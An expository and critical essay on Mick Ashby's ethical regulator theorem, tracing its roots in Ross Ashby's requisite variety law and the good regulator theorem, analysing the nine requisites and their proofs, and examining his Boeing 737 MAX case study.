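# Mick Ashby's Ethical Regulator Theorem

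## The cybernetic results it starts from, 1956 to 1970

The ethical regulator theorem is a claim in cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines. A regulator is a person, machine or institution that chooses actions to keep another system's outcomes within a desired range. According to the theorem, nine properties are necessary and sufficient for a regulator to be both effective and ethical: purpose, truth, variety, predictability, intelligence, influence, ethics, integrity and transparency. Mick Ashby first stated it in *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (2017), and he added an argument that he labelled a proof in a longer paper of the same title (2020). He is the grandson of W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972), an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics. Mick Ashby's background is in computer science and artificial intelligence, and he knew his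 grandfather's work mainly through his grandfather's papers. He spent four years of his spare time building the online archive of his grandfather's 7,189-page journal, according to the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive's *Ethical Systems & Ethical Cybernetics*.

Two of the nine properties come from Ross Ashby's results. Variety comes from the law of requisite variety, which he published in 1956, and predictability comes from the good regulator theorem, which he published with Roger Conant in 1970. Both results are short pieces of mathematics, and both are weaker than the slogans usually used to summarize them.

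### Regulation and requisite variety

One of the first examples of a regulator in Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) is a water-bath with a thermostat. Disturbances such as a cold draught or added cold water can push the temperature out of the range between 36 and 37°C, and the regulator responds to them. The disturbance and the response together determine the outcome, here the temperature, and the goal is the set of acceptable outcomes. An automatic pilot fits the same scheme, with gusts and moving passengers as the disturbances and the plane's yaw, pitch and roll as the outcome.

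Ross Ashby uses "variety" to mean the number of distinguishable items in a set, or the logarithm of that number. He treats a regulator as something that blocks the flow of variety from disturbances to outcomes. The temperature record of a bad water-bath shows when the draughts came, while that of a perfect one is a flat line. Similarly, passengers with a good pilot cannot tell whether it is gusty outside.

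Ross Ashby set up a game on a rectangular table. One player, D, picks a row, which stands for a disturbance. The other player, R, sees the row and picks a column, which stands for a response. The cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome. Ashby required that no column contain the same outcome twice, so no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. Without this condition, R's task can be too easy to be interesting. In one of his tables, a single column holds the wanted outcome in four of its five rows, so R can always pick that column if the fifth disturbance never occurs.

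With the condition in force, the law of requisite variety follows by counting. Suppose there are r disturbances and c responses. Any given outcome appears at most once in each column, hence at most c times in the whole table, so it can take care of at most c disturbances. Covering all r disturbances therefore takes at least r/c different outcomes. With nine disturbances and three responses, at least three outcomes will occur however cleverly R plays. Ross Ashby printed an example of that size, with disturbances numbered 1 to 9 and responses α, β and γ. Sorted by outcome, it comes to this:

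| Outcome | Disturbances against which R can get it, and the response needed |
|---|---|
| k | 1 (γ), 2 (α), 3 (β) |
| f | 1 (α or β), 2 (γ) |
| a | 3 (γ), 8 (α) |
| m | 3 (α), 6 (γ) |
| h | 6 (α or β), 9 (γ) |
| j | 7 (α), 8 (γ) |
| b | 4 (any response) |
| c | 5 (α or γ) |
| d | 7 (β or γ) |
| e | 2 (β) |
| q | 5 (β) |
| p | 8 (β) |
| l | 9 (α) |
| n | 9 (β) |

R can get k against the first three disturbances by responding with γ, α and β in turn. Each response produces k only once, so R must then accept a second outcome. The minimum is three outcomes, but R cannot achieve it in this example. R can get only b against disturbance 4, and only c or q against disturbance 5, neither of which is possible against any other disturbance. Of the seven remaining disturbances, k covers three and no other outcome covers more than two, so they require three outcomes. The best R can do is therefore five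 outcomes: k, b, c, h and j. A different table with nine rows and three columns could allow exactly three. Enough variety is thus necessary for a given degree of regulation, but may not be sufficient.

When variety is measured in logarithms, the law is that the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. This is the basis of the slogan "variety can destroy variety". Holding the outcome to a single value takes at least as many responses as disturbances, while a goal that allows three outcomes may need only a third as many.

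Ross Ashby also proved a version in terms of entropy, which matters for the later work. Entropy is Claude Shannon's measure of how uncertain a quantity is. For a quantity Z that takes values z with probabilities p(z), it is H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero when one value is certain and largest when all are equally likely. H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response R once the disturbance D is known, and E is the outcome. In these terms, the condition on the table becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), which means that once the response is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The derivation takes three steps.

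1. H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R), because both sides equal the joint entropy of D and R.
2. By the condition, the right-hand side is at most H(R) + H(E|R), which is the joint entropy of R and E and so cannot exceed H(R) + H(E).
3. Therefore H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

The quantity H(R) − H(R|D) is the information that the response carries about the disturbance, and only this part of the regulator's variety lowers the floor. A regulator that chooses its actions by flipping coins has plenty of variety, but none of it lowers the floor. For a given H(R), the floor is lowest when H(R|D) is zero, which means that the response is a fixed function of the disturbance. Ross Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication, and he set his readers a military exercise to illustrate this. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to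 manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute, at two bits a letter, for eight hours a day. Together they can send 576,000 bits a day, but the divisions' variety is ten million bits a day, so the general cannot completely regulate the enemy.

Ross Ashby stressed that the law does not depend on experiment. It states which arrangements of a table are possible, so no new device could disprove it. But anyone who applies the law to a hospital or a government has to show that the table for that case meets the law's condition, that no outcome occurs more than once in a column. Ashby also gave a weaker form for tables that do not meet this condition. If an outcome may occur up to k times in a column, the minimum variety of outcomes falls from r/c to r/(kc). Something other than the regulator, such as a tortoise's shell, then blocks some of the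 disturbances, so the regulator needs less variety.

### The good regulator theorem

By 1970 engineers were building models of systems they wanted to control, such as air traffic around New York, but they regarded model-making as one option among several. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that it was necessary. They use the example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The disturbances D include the angle of the bird's flight, the wind and the hunter's posture. S is the set of events in the system to be regulated, here the dynamics of bird and gun. R is the set of events in the regulator, the hunter's brain. S and R together determine an outcome in the set Z, which contains the goal set G, the shots that hit.

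They then considered three criteria for a "good" regulator: that the outcome always falls in G, that the outcomes have a small enough root-mean-square value on some numerical scale, or that the entropy H(Z) is small. They chose the last because it also works where observers can classify outcomes but cannot measure them, as with the species of fish in a trawl. An optimal regulator is therefore one that makes H(Z) as small as possible. The rest of the argument does not use G.

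The proof takes as given the probabilities of the system's states and the rule that assigns an outcome to each pair of state and action. A regulator is then a set of probabilities p(R|S), one distribution over actions for each state. The main step is to prove the lemma that, under an optimal regulator, every action with a positive probability in a given state leads to the same outcome. If this were false, an optimal regulator could, in some state, sometimes take an action leading to z1 and sometimes one leading to a different outcome z2. Shifting a little probability towards whichever of the two outcomes is more likely overall would make their probabilities more unequal while keeping the sum the same. That always lowers entropy, so the regulator could not have been optimal.

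If an optimal regulator can still take several actions in some state, they all give the same outcome there, so discarding all but one does not change the outcome. Doing this in every state makes the regulator a function h from states to actions. Conant and Ashby call this the simplest optimal regulator, and they call it a model of S in the sense that it is a function of S.

A small case shows each part at work. Let there be three equally likely states and two actions.

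| State | Action r1 | Action r2 |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | a | b |
| s2 | b | a |
| s3 | a | a |

A regulator that takes r1 in s1, flips a coin in s2 and takes either action in s3 produces outcome a five times in six and b once in six, an entropy of about 0.65 bits. By the lemma, an optimal regulator cannot flip the coin in s2. Always taking r2 there produces a in every case and reduces the entropy to zero. An optimal regulator must therefore take r1 in s1 and r2 in s2, but it can take either action in s3. If it chooses at random in s3, it still produces a every time and is as good as one that doesn't, but its action is not a function of the state. The action is a function of the state only in the simplest optimal regulators.

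Without s3, a regulator that takes r2 in s1 and r1 in s2 always produces b, so its entropy is also zero. If a is a hit and b a miss, a hunter who always misses has the same entropy as one who always hits. Conant and Ashby noticed that quite different distributions of outcomes can share the same minimum entropy, but they set this aside as a complication that would not affect the proof. The proof does hold, since each of these regulators is a function of the state, but the complication affects what "good" can mean. Alfred Harwood, in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), repeats an example of a thermostat that reliably brings a room to 350°F, and he recommends treating low entropy as a necessary or desirable feature of a good regulator, but not a sufficient one. Low entropy isn't always necessary either, because a regulator with a wide goal set G can meet its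 goal while its outcomes vary freely within G.

### The title and the proof

Conant and Ashby proved a weaker statement than the title of their paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." The mathematical physicist John Baez pointed this out in a 2016 blog post. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth called the title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), agree that Conant and Ashby's paper does not strictly show what its title claims.

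Part of the gap comes from the word "every", because the regulator that randomises in s3 is optimal but is not a function of the state. Conant and Ashby concede this in their comments on the theorem, where they call such regulators "unnecessarily complex". The concession matters little, because anyone can turn such a regulator into a function of the state without making it worse.

The word "model" is a more serious problem. The 1970 abstract states that the regulator will be isomorphic with the system, which suggests a one-to-one correspondence of structure. The theorem establishes only a mapping, which may merge states. In the example above, three states map to two actions, so an observer who sees only the action cannot always recover the state. If r1 gave a in all three states, a regulator that always took r1 would be optimal. By the paper's definition it would model its system, because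 a constant is a function of the state, yet its behaviour would carry no information about the system. Harwood finds it unreasonable to call that a model, and it is hard to disagree. The 1970 theorem lacks the 1956 law's condition that a single response cannot give the same outcome twice.

At the other extreme, Wentworth observes, the system could be very complicated and the regulator could merely copy its state, and that too would count. He also points out that the proof assumes the regulator knows S perfectly when it chooses its action, although the paper's first diagram shows it receiving information about the disturbances. Without that assumption, the result can fail. Suppose s1 and s2 are the only states, they are equally likely, and the regulator cannot tell them apart. Whatever it does, a and b each come up half the time, so a regulator that flips a coin does as well as any other blind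 regulator. Yet in s1 it sometimes produces a and sometimes b, which the lemma forbids. Wentworth shows that the result still holds if the regulator receives some input from which it could work out the state exactly. Even then, the conclusion is only that the regulator behaves as if it had first reconstructed the state and then chosen its action. It may contain nothing that does any reconstructing.

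This helps to explain a long-standing mismatch that Virgo and colleagues describe. Researchers in artificial life have built many simple agents that manage their tasks with no apparent internal model. These agents are consistent with the 1970 theorem, which requires so little, even though they seem to contradict the paper's title. Wentworth and Virgo's group have each proved replacement theorems with a richer notion of model. A 2022 forum post, *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the original theorem correct but trivial. That seems about right for the mathematics, but Conant and Ashby's further conclusion, that the brain must model its environment, needs support from elsewhere.

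Mick Ashby saw that "good" in the title is ambiguous, a point these critics do not discuss. A regulator that is good at regulating need not be morally good, so he uses "effective" for the first meaning and "ethical" for the second. However, he repeats the title's mathematical claim, writing that the 1970 theorem proved that every effective regulator must be a model of its system. In the same passage he adds that an effective regulator need not be optimal, but the proof covers only optimal regulators. The regulator that flipped a coin in s2 reached outcome a five times in six, which many people would call effective, yet its action was not a function of the state.

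## The nine requisites and the argument for them, 2017 to 2020

Once Mick Ashby had separated "effective" from "ethical", he could ask what a regulator needs to be both. He judged that variety and predictability, the two properties he took from his grandfather's results, were not enough even for effective regulation. He explains in the 2020 version of *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* why he found little help elsewhere. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster had proposed that people should always act to increase the number of choices. Mick Ashby objects that an engineer who followed this advice when designing a crewed spacecraft would keep adding propulsion systems, which would add weight, cost and ways to fail. Stafford Beer's viable system model, a general scheme for the structure of organisations, places ethics at one level of a hierarchy. Mick Ashby compares this to setting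 up an ethics committee, which delegates the problem without solving it. He also dismisses the AI ethics guidelines of IBM and the European Commission because they list requirements without giving designers a repeatable method.

Mick Ashby models ethics inspection on restaurant inspection, in which an inspector checks a fixed set of points, such as food storage and signs of vermin, and either certifies the restaurant or lists what it has to fix. To find the points that an ethics inspector should check, he examined a miscellany of systems, including cash machines, juries, voting machines, dating systems, central banks and corrupt politicians. The 2019 preprint of the paper gives the number as 16. He calls the analysis "exploratory and unstructured". For each system, he noted whatever he had not met before and asked how a bad actor could subvert it. For example, somebody might threaten a jury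 or blackmail a judge, and most computers accept their inputs as true without corroboration. Systems that control money need an audit trail and physical protection against tampering. He then looked for the smallest set of properties that would counter every weakness he had found, and arrived at nine.

This is a sensible way to draw up a list, but it cannot show that the list is complete, because a seventeenth system might have added a tenth property. (This criticism and those that follow are original analysis, except where a named source makes them.)

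### The nine requisites

| Requisite | What the regulator must have | Necessary to be effective? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Goals in an unambiguous order of priority | Yes |
| Truth | Reliable information about the past and present, and reliable interpretations of it | Yes |
| Variety | A range of possible actions as rich as the range of disturbances | Yes |
| Predictability | Models of the regulated system and of the regulator itself, accurate enough to rank actions by their outcomes | Yes |
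| Intelligence | The ability to choose the best of the possible actions | Yes |
| Influence | Pathways that carry the effects of its actions to the regulated system | Yes |
| Ethics | Laws, regulations and rules in an unambiguous order of priority, all ranking above its goals | No |
| Integrity | Protection of every subsystem against tampering, and monitoring that detects violations | No |
| Transparency | Records or witnesses that can later prove it acted ethically | No |

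Mick Ashby claims that the first six requisites are necessary and sufficient for a regulator to be effective, and that all nine are necessary and sufficient for it to be both effective and ethical. In a self-driving car, for example, the purpose might be to reach an address, truth would come from sensors and maps, variety would be the available ways to steer and brake, and the car would exert influence through its wheels.

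Some requisites are narrower or broader than their names suggest. Truth does not require perfect information. Mick Ashby compares the regulator to a good judge, who has to reach a verdict beyond reasonable doubt from unreliable evidence. Intelligence means only the ability to make an informed selection, so a simple algorithm can have it. Influence is a property of the connections between the regulator and the world. He uses it to correct an overstatement of the law of requisite variety, the idea that whichever part of a system has the most variety will control it. Of two politicians, the one who can buy more advertising often beats the one with more varied things to say. A gun gives a robber only one more option but makes him far more effective. The correction is fair and consistent with the 1956 law, whose table assumes that every response affects the outcome.

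The 2017 paper listed the same nine requisites in a different order and already called them necessary and sufficient. It described ethics as prioritised "values", which later became "rules". The new word and the new order both appear in a copy of Ashby's web text, *Ethical Regulator Theorem* (2018), posted that September. The 2017 "values" were already meant to codify rules, regulations and laws, so the change in wording is smaller than it looks. More importantly, the 2017 paper has no proof section. It ends with several pages of quotations, including some from Gandhi and Han Solo, and a one-paragraph conclusion. The arguments for necessity and sufficiency are in the 2019 preprint, and the 2020 version repeats them almost unchanged.

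### Ethics as law

"Ethical" has a restricted meaning in these papers. Mick Ashby rejects any absolute standard across all cultures and defines ethical behaviour as whatever a given society accepts. Since societies mostly express this through laws, regulations, rules and customs, he treats obeying them as behaving ethically. He leaves it to lawmakers to decide what the rules should be. For example, a runaway train might be about to kill several people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill fewer. If lawmakers have already decided that deaths must be minimised, a programmer can write that as a rule, and the machine that follows it faces no dilemma. He concludes that there is "absolutely no need" for autonomous systems that can resolve genuine ethical dilemmas. In *Problems with Abstract Observers and Advantages of a Model-Centric Paradigm* (2022), he equates an ethical regulator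 with a strictly law-abiding one and excludes ethical reasoning and questioning from the term.

An ethical schema is the prioritised set of rules that a regulator must obey, tied to a legal jurisdiction. A machine would load its schema as software modules, much as a computer loads device drivers, and an organisation run by humans would issue and certify the modules. A robot that carries a gun and drives on roads would need valid modules for gun law and traffic rules. Without them, it would automatically lose the ability to use its gun or drive. At a border it would switch to another country's modules, and the modules' order of priority would settle conflicts, such as those between national and state law. Mick Ashby argues that the rest of the machine can safely generate options freely, because the rules apply to every candidate action and will block any unethical one before the machine acts.

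Ashby's example of a self-driving car shows how much depends on the schema. In the 2017 paper, the car enters India, fails to load the Indian traffic module and hits a cow to avoid hitting a person. He writes that the manufacturer could be liable for the crime of killing a sacred animal. The 2020 version replaces the person with a dog. The original version shows more plainly that, under his definition, an ethical regulator would hit the person in a jurisdiction that ranked cows above people.

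Mick Ashby concedes in the 2020 paper that a machine of this kind could follow evil laws without question, as many citizens do, and gives the laws of Nazi Germany as an example. He replies that evil laws are a political problem that each society must resolve for itself, and that the problem is outside the paper's scope. That is a reasonable limit for a theory of compliance, just as the engineers who design a car's brakes don't set the speed limit. But it changes what the theorem guarantees, because a ministry that carried out a brutal deportation law efficiently, with tamper-proof systems and complete records, could satisfy all nine requisites.

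Mick Ashby had offered an alternative in *How to Apply the Ethical Regulator Theorem to Crises* (2018), where he required the rules to include honesty, respect for human rights and not harming people. That would exclude the worst laws, but it needs a standard above the law of the land, and in 2020 he denied that there is one. Yet the 2020 paper includes Martin Luther King's remark that everything Hitler did in Germany was "legal", and near its end Mick Ashby writes that "laws are made by bad people for bad people". That belief is hard to reconcile with letting the law define what is ethical.

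Settling dilemmas in advance is also difficult in practice. Legislators often choose vague standards such as "reasonable care" because they cannot foresee every case, and leave drivers, doctors and judges to work out what the standard requires. A machine that must obey such a law needs some of the judgement that the modules were supposed to make unnecessary. Mick Ashby limits his claim to "anticipated situations", which excludes many of the hard ones.

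### The effectiveness formula

The 2020 paper expresses the first six requisites as a product:

Effectiveness = Purpose × Truth × Variety × Predictability × Intelligence × Influence

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, where 1 means perfect or optimal. For an ethical regulator, (Variety − Ethics) replaces Variety, because its ethical rules exclude some possible actions. If all six factors are 0.9, effectiveness is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 0.53. If Ethics is 0.2, the variety factor falls to 0.7 and effectiveness to about 0.41. Mick Ashby says this captures the advantage that politicians and businessmen who lie and cheat have over ethical ones.

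The 2017 formula, which Ashby called a "pseudo-metric", left out purpose. It also put no upper limit on influence, on the grounds that money can buy unlimited media influence, so a rich enough candidate could make up for almost any other weakness. Every factor is now capped at 1, which prevents this because the product can never exceed its smallest factor.

He adds that it is "neither necessary nor possible" to calculate meaningful values, and that the formula is meant to show how effectiveness depends on the requisites. It shows that a serious weakness in any one of them is enough to ruin the whole. But taking the smallest of the six factors would show this too, and would give 0.9 in the example instead of 0.53. He gives no reason to prefer multiplication, and nobody could find out which is better without a way to measure the factors. He also notes that he built the formula from the answers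 to his necessity question, so the agreement between the two does not confirm the theorem.

Subtracting ethics from variety is harder to defend. Forbidding an action should lower effectiveness only if the regulator had a use for it. Suppose again that a regulator's goal is outcome a and that it faces three equally likely states. Action r1 gives a, b and a in the three states, action r2 gives b, a and a, and an added action r3 always gives b. The regulator can get a every time without r3, so a rule against r3 removes a third of its actions without making it less effective. A rule against r1 also removes a third of its actions, but the regulator then gets a only two times in three. The loss of effectiveness depends on which actions a rule forbids, so it cannot be calculated from their number alone. Mick Ashby uses his spacecraft example to make the related point that options beyond those a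 system needs have no value.

He could answer that "Ethics" in the formula stands only for the useful variety that the rules remove. The term would then not measure how ethical the regulator is, and the cheat would have no advantage where the rules forbid nothing useful. His treatment of lying is also inconsistent. The 2020 paper's account of intelligence requires any communication that the regulator selects to be as truthful as possible. Intelligence is one of the six requisites for effectiveness alone, so a liar should be less effective on that account, yet he uses the formula to explain why liars do better.

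### The argument for necessity

The proof that the requisites are necessary takes two short paragraphs and a table. For each requisite, the reader asks whether a regulator could be effective or ethical without it. If not, the requisite is necessary. Mick Ashby finds the answers "rather obvious", and suggests covering each requisite in the paper's diagram with a thumb to see whether the rest would still work.

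An argument like this shows at most that neither Mick Ashby nor the reader can think of an exception, and a simple thermostat looks like an exception to the predictability requisite. A metal strip bends as the room cools, closing a switch that turns on the heating, and straightens as the room warms, opening the switch. Virgo and colleagues suggest that a good thermostat might be one that keeps its surroundings between 19 and 25°C, and this device can do that in an ordinary house. It has no model of itself and does not rank actions. It models the room only in the very weak sense of the 1970 theorem, in that its action is a function of the temperature. Ashby's definition of predictability requires much more than that theorem, although he describes predictability as "nothing other than" the theorem.

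Mick Ashby wrote in 2017 that a regulator can be effective without being optimal, so the thermostat's imperfection does not stop it from being effective. The thermostat senses only the outcome, not the disturbances, and the better it holds the outcome steady, the less information it gets. W. Ross Ashby pointed out that such a regulator "cannot be perfect", a passage that *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) quotes in a discussion of language models as judges.

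A better reply is that the design contains the model. Ashby's 2022 paper allows a regulator's intelligence to be "baked into the design", and the same might be true of the knowledge that heating warms a room. His 2018 paper on crises also counts heuristics and instinct under predictability. Virgo and colleagues prove, for their own definition of regulation, that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model of its environment, although the model may be trivial. All these replies defend the requisite by broadening what counts as predictability. If a bent strip of metal has it, then so does anything that works, and an inspector would learn nothing by checking a design for it.

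Transparency fails the test in a different way. Mick Ashby bases it on what he calls the law of ethical transparency, by which a system is truly ethical only if it is always possible to prove afterwards that it acted ethically under the appropriate schema. Suppose two guards each spend the night alone in a museum and obey every rule, but one guard's camera has failed without his knowing. They behave identically, yet by this law only the guard who was recorded is truly ethical, even though the recording did nothing to produce the good conduct it proves.

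Recording is still useful, because people often behave better when they know that others can check, and an audit trail helps engineers find out what went wrong. Mick Ashby's stated aim is to build systems that are "certifiably and reliably law-abiding", and nobody can certify conduct without evidence. Transparency is therefore necessary for certification, whereas the theorem makes it necessary for being ethical. Integrity raises the same problem, since a system that nobody attacks can behave well without any resistance to tampering.

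The table of answers also makes the six requisites of effectiveness necessary for being ethical. A town clerk who obeys every rule but always picks the least useful lawful option lacks intelligence in Mick Ashby's sense. According to the table, the clerk is therefore not ethical, even though Ashby says "ethical" means strictly law-abiding.

### The argument for sufficiency

Mick Ashby concedes that the sufficiency of the nine requisites is "not so simple" to prove. He asserts that effective systems and ethical systems exist, then asks whether any of them relies on something the requisites do not cover. For all the systems he has considered, his answer is no. He admits that a single counterexample would refute him. If someone found one, he would thank them, add the missing requisite, reassert the claim and challenge people to find an exception.

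This argument has another problem besides the small number of systems. If the nine requisites are sufficient, then every regulator that has all nine is effective and ethical, so a test of the claim would look for a regulator that has all nine and still fails. Mick Ashby instead looks at regulators that succeed and asks whether they use anything else. Even if none of them do, another regulator could have all nine requisites and fail.

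The promise to add requisites is the main reason not to call the result a theorem in the mathematical sense. Mathematicians also repair a statement when somebody finds a counterexample, but they then have to prove the new version. Mick Ashby asserts in advance that it will always be possible to extend the list, so a counterexample counts against the claim only until he adds an item. The 1956 law, by contrast, follows by counting from a stated condition, so no future table can meet the condition and break the law. The ethical regulator theorem has no comparable assumptions from which the nine requisites follow. It is a revisable checklist, like the pilots' checklists that airlines amend after accidents. Such lists can be very useful, but they do not support deductions. In the 2018 paper Mick Ashby nevertheless infers from the theorem that the root cause of a failure to avert a crisis cannot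 lie outside the nine dimensions.

If being ethical means obeying the rules, the ethical half of the sufficiency claim is true by definition, because integrity includes obeying them. The 2020 paper lists "compliance with all laws, regulations, and rules" under integrity, and the 2018 paper has "actually following the ethical rules without exceptions". On this reading, the other eight requisites add nothing to that half of the claim, and a designer still doesn't know how to achieve compliance.

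In his 2020 paper, Mick Ashby introduces the nine requisites as necessary and sufficient to "guarantee" that a system will behave ethically. He evidently does not mean a literal guarantee, because he later discusses what happens when an ethically adequate system violates an ethical constraint, "as they sometimes will". His example is a faulty neural network that mistakes a boy leading a cow for a calf leading a man. By his definition, an ethically adequate system satisfies all nine requisites, so such a violation is a counterexample to the guarantee. Perfect information would prevent the mistake, but he explicitly does not require it. He could instead make the much weaker but plausible claim that the requisites make violations rarer and easier to trace.

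Towards the end of the 2020 paper, Mick Ashby lists the nine requisites that he wants cyberneticists to apply and adds a tenth, "empathic love". He argues that only people who love humanity and the biosphere unconditionally have a selfless desire to improve the world. Yet in a table of consequences in the same paper, he writes that the theorem is sufficient as it stands and that "Nothing else is required." The most charitable interpretation is that the tenth requisite is an appeal to his readers and not a change to the theorem. If he meant it literally, he would have to extend the list under his own rule for missing requisites. In July 2026 the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive still listed nine.

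## Applications to design, superintelligence and cybernetic theory, 2020 to 2022

In the 2020 version of *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems*, Mick Ashby explains how he wanted inspectors and designers to use the nine requisites. For each requisite, an evaluation team asks how the system could fail or how somebody could subvert it in that respect, how the designers could improve it, and whether it is adequate. The system is "ethically adequate" if it and all its significant subsystems satisfy all nine requisites. If not, the team lists the weaknesses and recommends repairs.

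Ashby writes the verdict on a system S as a function, IsEthical(S), which returns True, False or Undecidable. Undecidable means that S is too inconsistent, contradictory or opaque to judge, and he advises treating such a system as inadequate until somebody shows otherwise. A second function, MakeEthical(S), returns the set of changes that would make S adequate, or the empty set if it already is. He gives no procedure for calculating either function. For example, he writes that IsEthical(Capitalism) = False and that MakeEthical(Capitalism) = {Ethics, Integrity, Transparency}, which lists what he thinks capitalism lacks but not how to supply it.

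In an ordinary design process, analysts write the requirements, designers turn them into a specification, and builders implement it. Mick Ashby adds two acceptance tests, one for the requirements and one for the specification, and any document that fails is sent back for revision. He concludes that if both documents pass and the builders follow the specification, the finished system will be ethically adequate. Monitoring built into each released system reports problems to the analysts, who can order an update, a redesign or a switch to a fail-safe mode.

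Mick Ashby modelled his evaluation process on restaurant hygiene inspections, but it relies more on the evaluators' judgement. A hygiene inspector visits a working kitchen, measures the fridge's temperature and compares it with a limit, so a second inspector should get the same result. Mick Ashby's evaluators mostly read documents and have to imagine failures, which he likens to penetration testing, where experts try to break into a computer system on its owner's behalf. They have no set limit for judging whether truth or integrity is adequate. He says the 27 questions improve on ad hoc methods, whose results depend on who performs them, but the answers to such open questions will also depend on who gives them. The evaluators also have to decide which subsystems are "significant", a qualifier that exempts parts such as a brake pedal from needing their own ethics and audit trail.

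He wants the team to include everyone who worked on the document, alongside certified consultants with fewer blind spots. It makes sense to question the designers, since they know the most about their design, but letting them share in the verdict creates a conflict of interest.

Mick Ashby also claims that people can use the theorem only for good, just as hygiene inspections can only make restaurants cleaner. This is wrong, because six of the nine requisites concern effectiveness alone. Burglars who worked through the 18 questions about those six would become more effective at burglary.

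### The Boeing 737 MAX

Ashby's main worked example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its manoeuvring characteristics augmentation system (MCAS) was software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when it calculated that the plane was climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. On 29 October 2018 a faulty reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 MCAS again activated wrongly, on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and the crash killed 157 people.

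Mick Ashby argues that the evaluation would have exposed the fault with its first question about truth, "How can the MCAS system fail or be subverted in the truth dimension?" An obvious answer is that the only sensor might fail. He lists 15 problems, with at least one under each requisite.

| Requisite | Problems he lists |
|---|---|
| Purpose | MCAS overrides the pilot instead of assisting |
| Truth | It depends on one sensor; it ignores other data that could corroborate the reading |
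| Variety | It takes options away from the pilot; turning it off also disables the electric trim switches, leaving a hand wheel that pilots might struggle to turn |
| Predictability | Boeing's tests did not cover a failed sensor; Boeing avoided the cost of retraining pilots, which left them with inaccurate mental models |
| Intelligence | Its fixed strategy was to override an experienced pilot; it did not disengage when the aircraft was about to hit the ground |
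| Influence | It had too much control over the tail stabiliser |
| Ethics | Boeing assumed that the stall detection was always right and gave pilots no simple way to turn MCAS off; it sold a second sensor and a warning of disagreement between sensors as optional extras |
| Integrity | A single sensor broke the aviation rule that safety-critical parts need a backup; fear must have silenced worried employees |
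| Transparency | Boeing did not tell airlines about MCAS and removed it from the pilots' manual |

He says the table demonstrates the "extensive coverage" of the nine dimensions, but many of its entries describe the same faults. Entries under truth, predictability, ethics and integrity describe the single sensor, and entries under purpose, variety, intelligence, influence and ethics describe MCAS's power over the pilot. The categories are so flexible that an evaluator who already knows about a fault can usually fit it into one of them.

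A retrospective evaluation can show that the questions cover the known causes, and perhaps that they would have prompted the right discussion, but not that a team in 2015 would have picked out the sensor from hundreds of other concerns, or how many harmless features the team would have wrongly flagged. Engineers also have older methods for finding single points of failure. A fairer test would give several teams a set of designs with faults known only to the experimenters, have half the teams use the 27 questions and half a standard method, and compare the numbers of faults found and false alarms.

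Boeing employees did ask, so in this case there is also direct evidence of what asking would have done. In 2015 an employee who represented the interests of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, inside the company asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed "culture of concealment" in 737 MAX design, report says*. Boeing still delivered the aircraft with MCAS relying on one sensor. CBS News reports that in a 2012 simulator test a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation, and found the condition "catastrophic". Six internal reports recorded the result, but Boeing never told the FAA or the airlines, and the FAA's rules did not require it to.

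So the problem lay more in what Boeing did with the answer than in a failure to ask the question. Mick Ashby's process addresses this by requiring the company to investigate each problem and then either fix it or record the decision not to, in an audit trail that a court could use against the whole chain of command. This might have changed some decisions, but Boeing would have had to adopt the process voluntarily and run it honestly under the same commercial pressure. Ashby recognizes this difficulty. He has little faith in politicians and looks instead to insurers, who could refuse to pay for disasters that a company had not made an adequate effort to prevent.

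The official inquiry also raises a problem for his definition of ethics as law. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames faulty engineering assumptions, secretive management and grossly insufficient oversight, and rejects any single cause. Both Boeing and the FAA, it notes, suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The committee held that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved that the regulations needed repair. Under his definition, an evaluator who accepted Boeing's and the FAA's reading of the rules could have judged the aircraft ethical. Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reports that the FAA later required MCAS to take data from two sensors.

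### Crises and the law of inevitable ethical inadequacy

Mick Ashby had already used the nine requisites retrospectively in his 2018 paper on crises, as categories for root causes. He gives sample questions for each. For truth, investigators ask who might have an incentive to be dishonest, and for influence, they ask whether enough food, water, money and people are available. For most of the nine, they also ask whether a similar weakness affected the response to an earlier crisis, and whether anyone has fixed it since. Ashby recommends checking proposed interventions in the same way, because rushed relief efforts often neglect theft and corruption, and medicines end up on the black market.

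These are good questions to ask in an emergency. However, he claims that taking the dimensions one at a time reduces cognitive complexity by a factor of nine, which would be true only if the dimensions were equal in size and did not interact. In the Boeing case they interacted heavily. The bad reading was dangerous because MCAS had so much influence and the pilots knew so little about it. The paper contains no full analysis of any particular crisis.

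In 2020 Ashby added the "law of inevitable ethical inadequacy" to explain why so many systems fail his tests. According to this law, people who don't specify that they need a secure ethical system will get "an insecure unethical system". He reasons that a system can be effective without ethics, integrity or transparency, so unless the requirements mention them, designers will optimise for effectiveness and avoid the extra cost, which guarantees an inadequate result.

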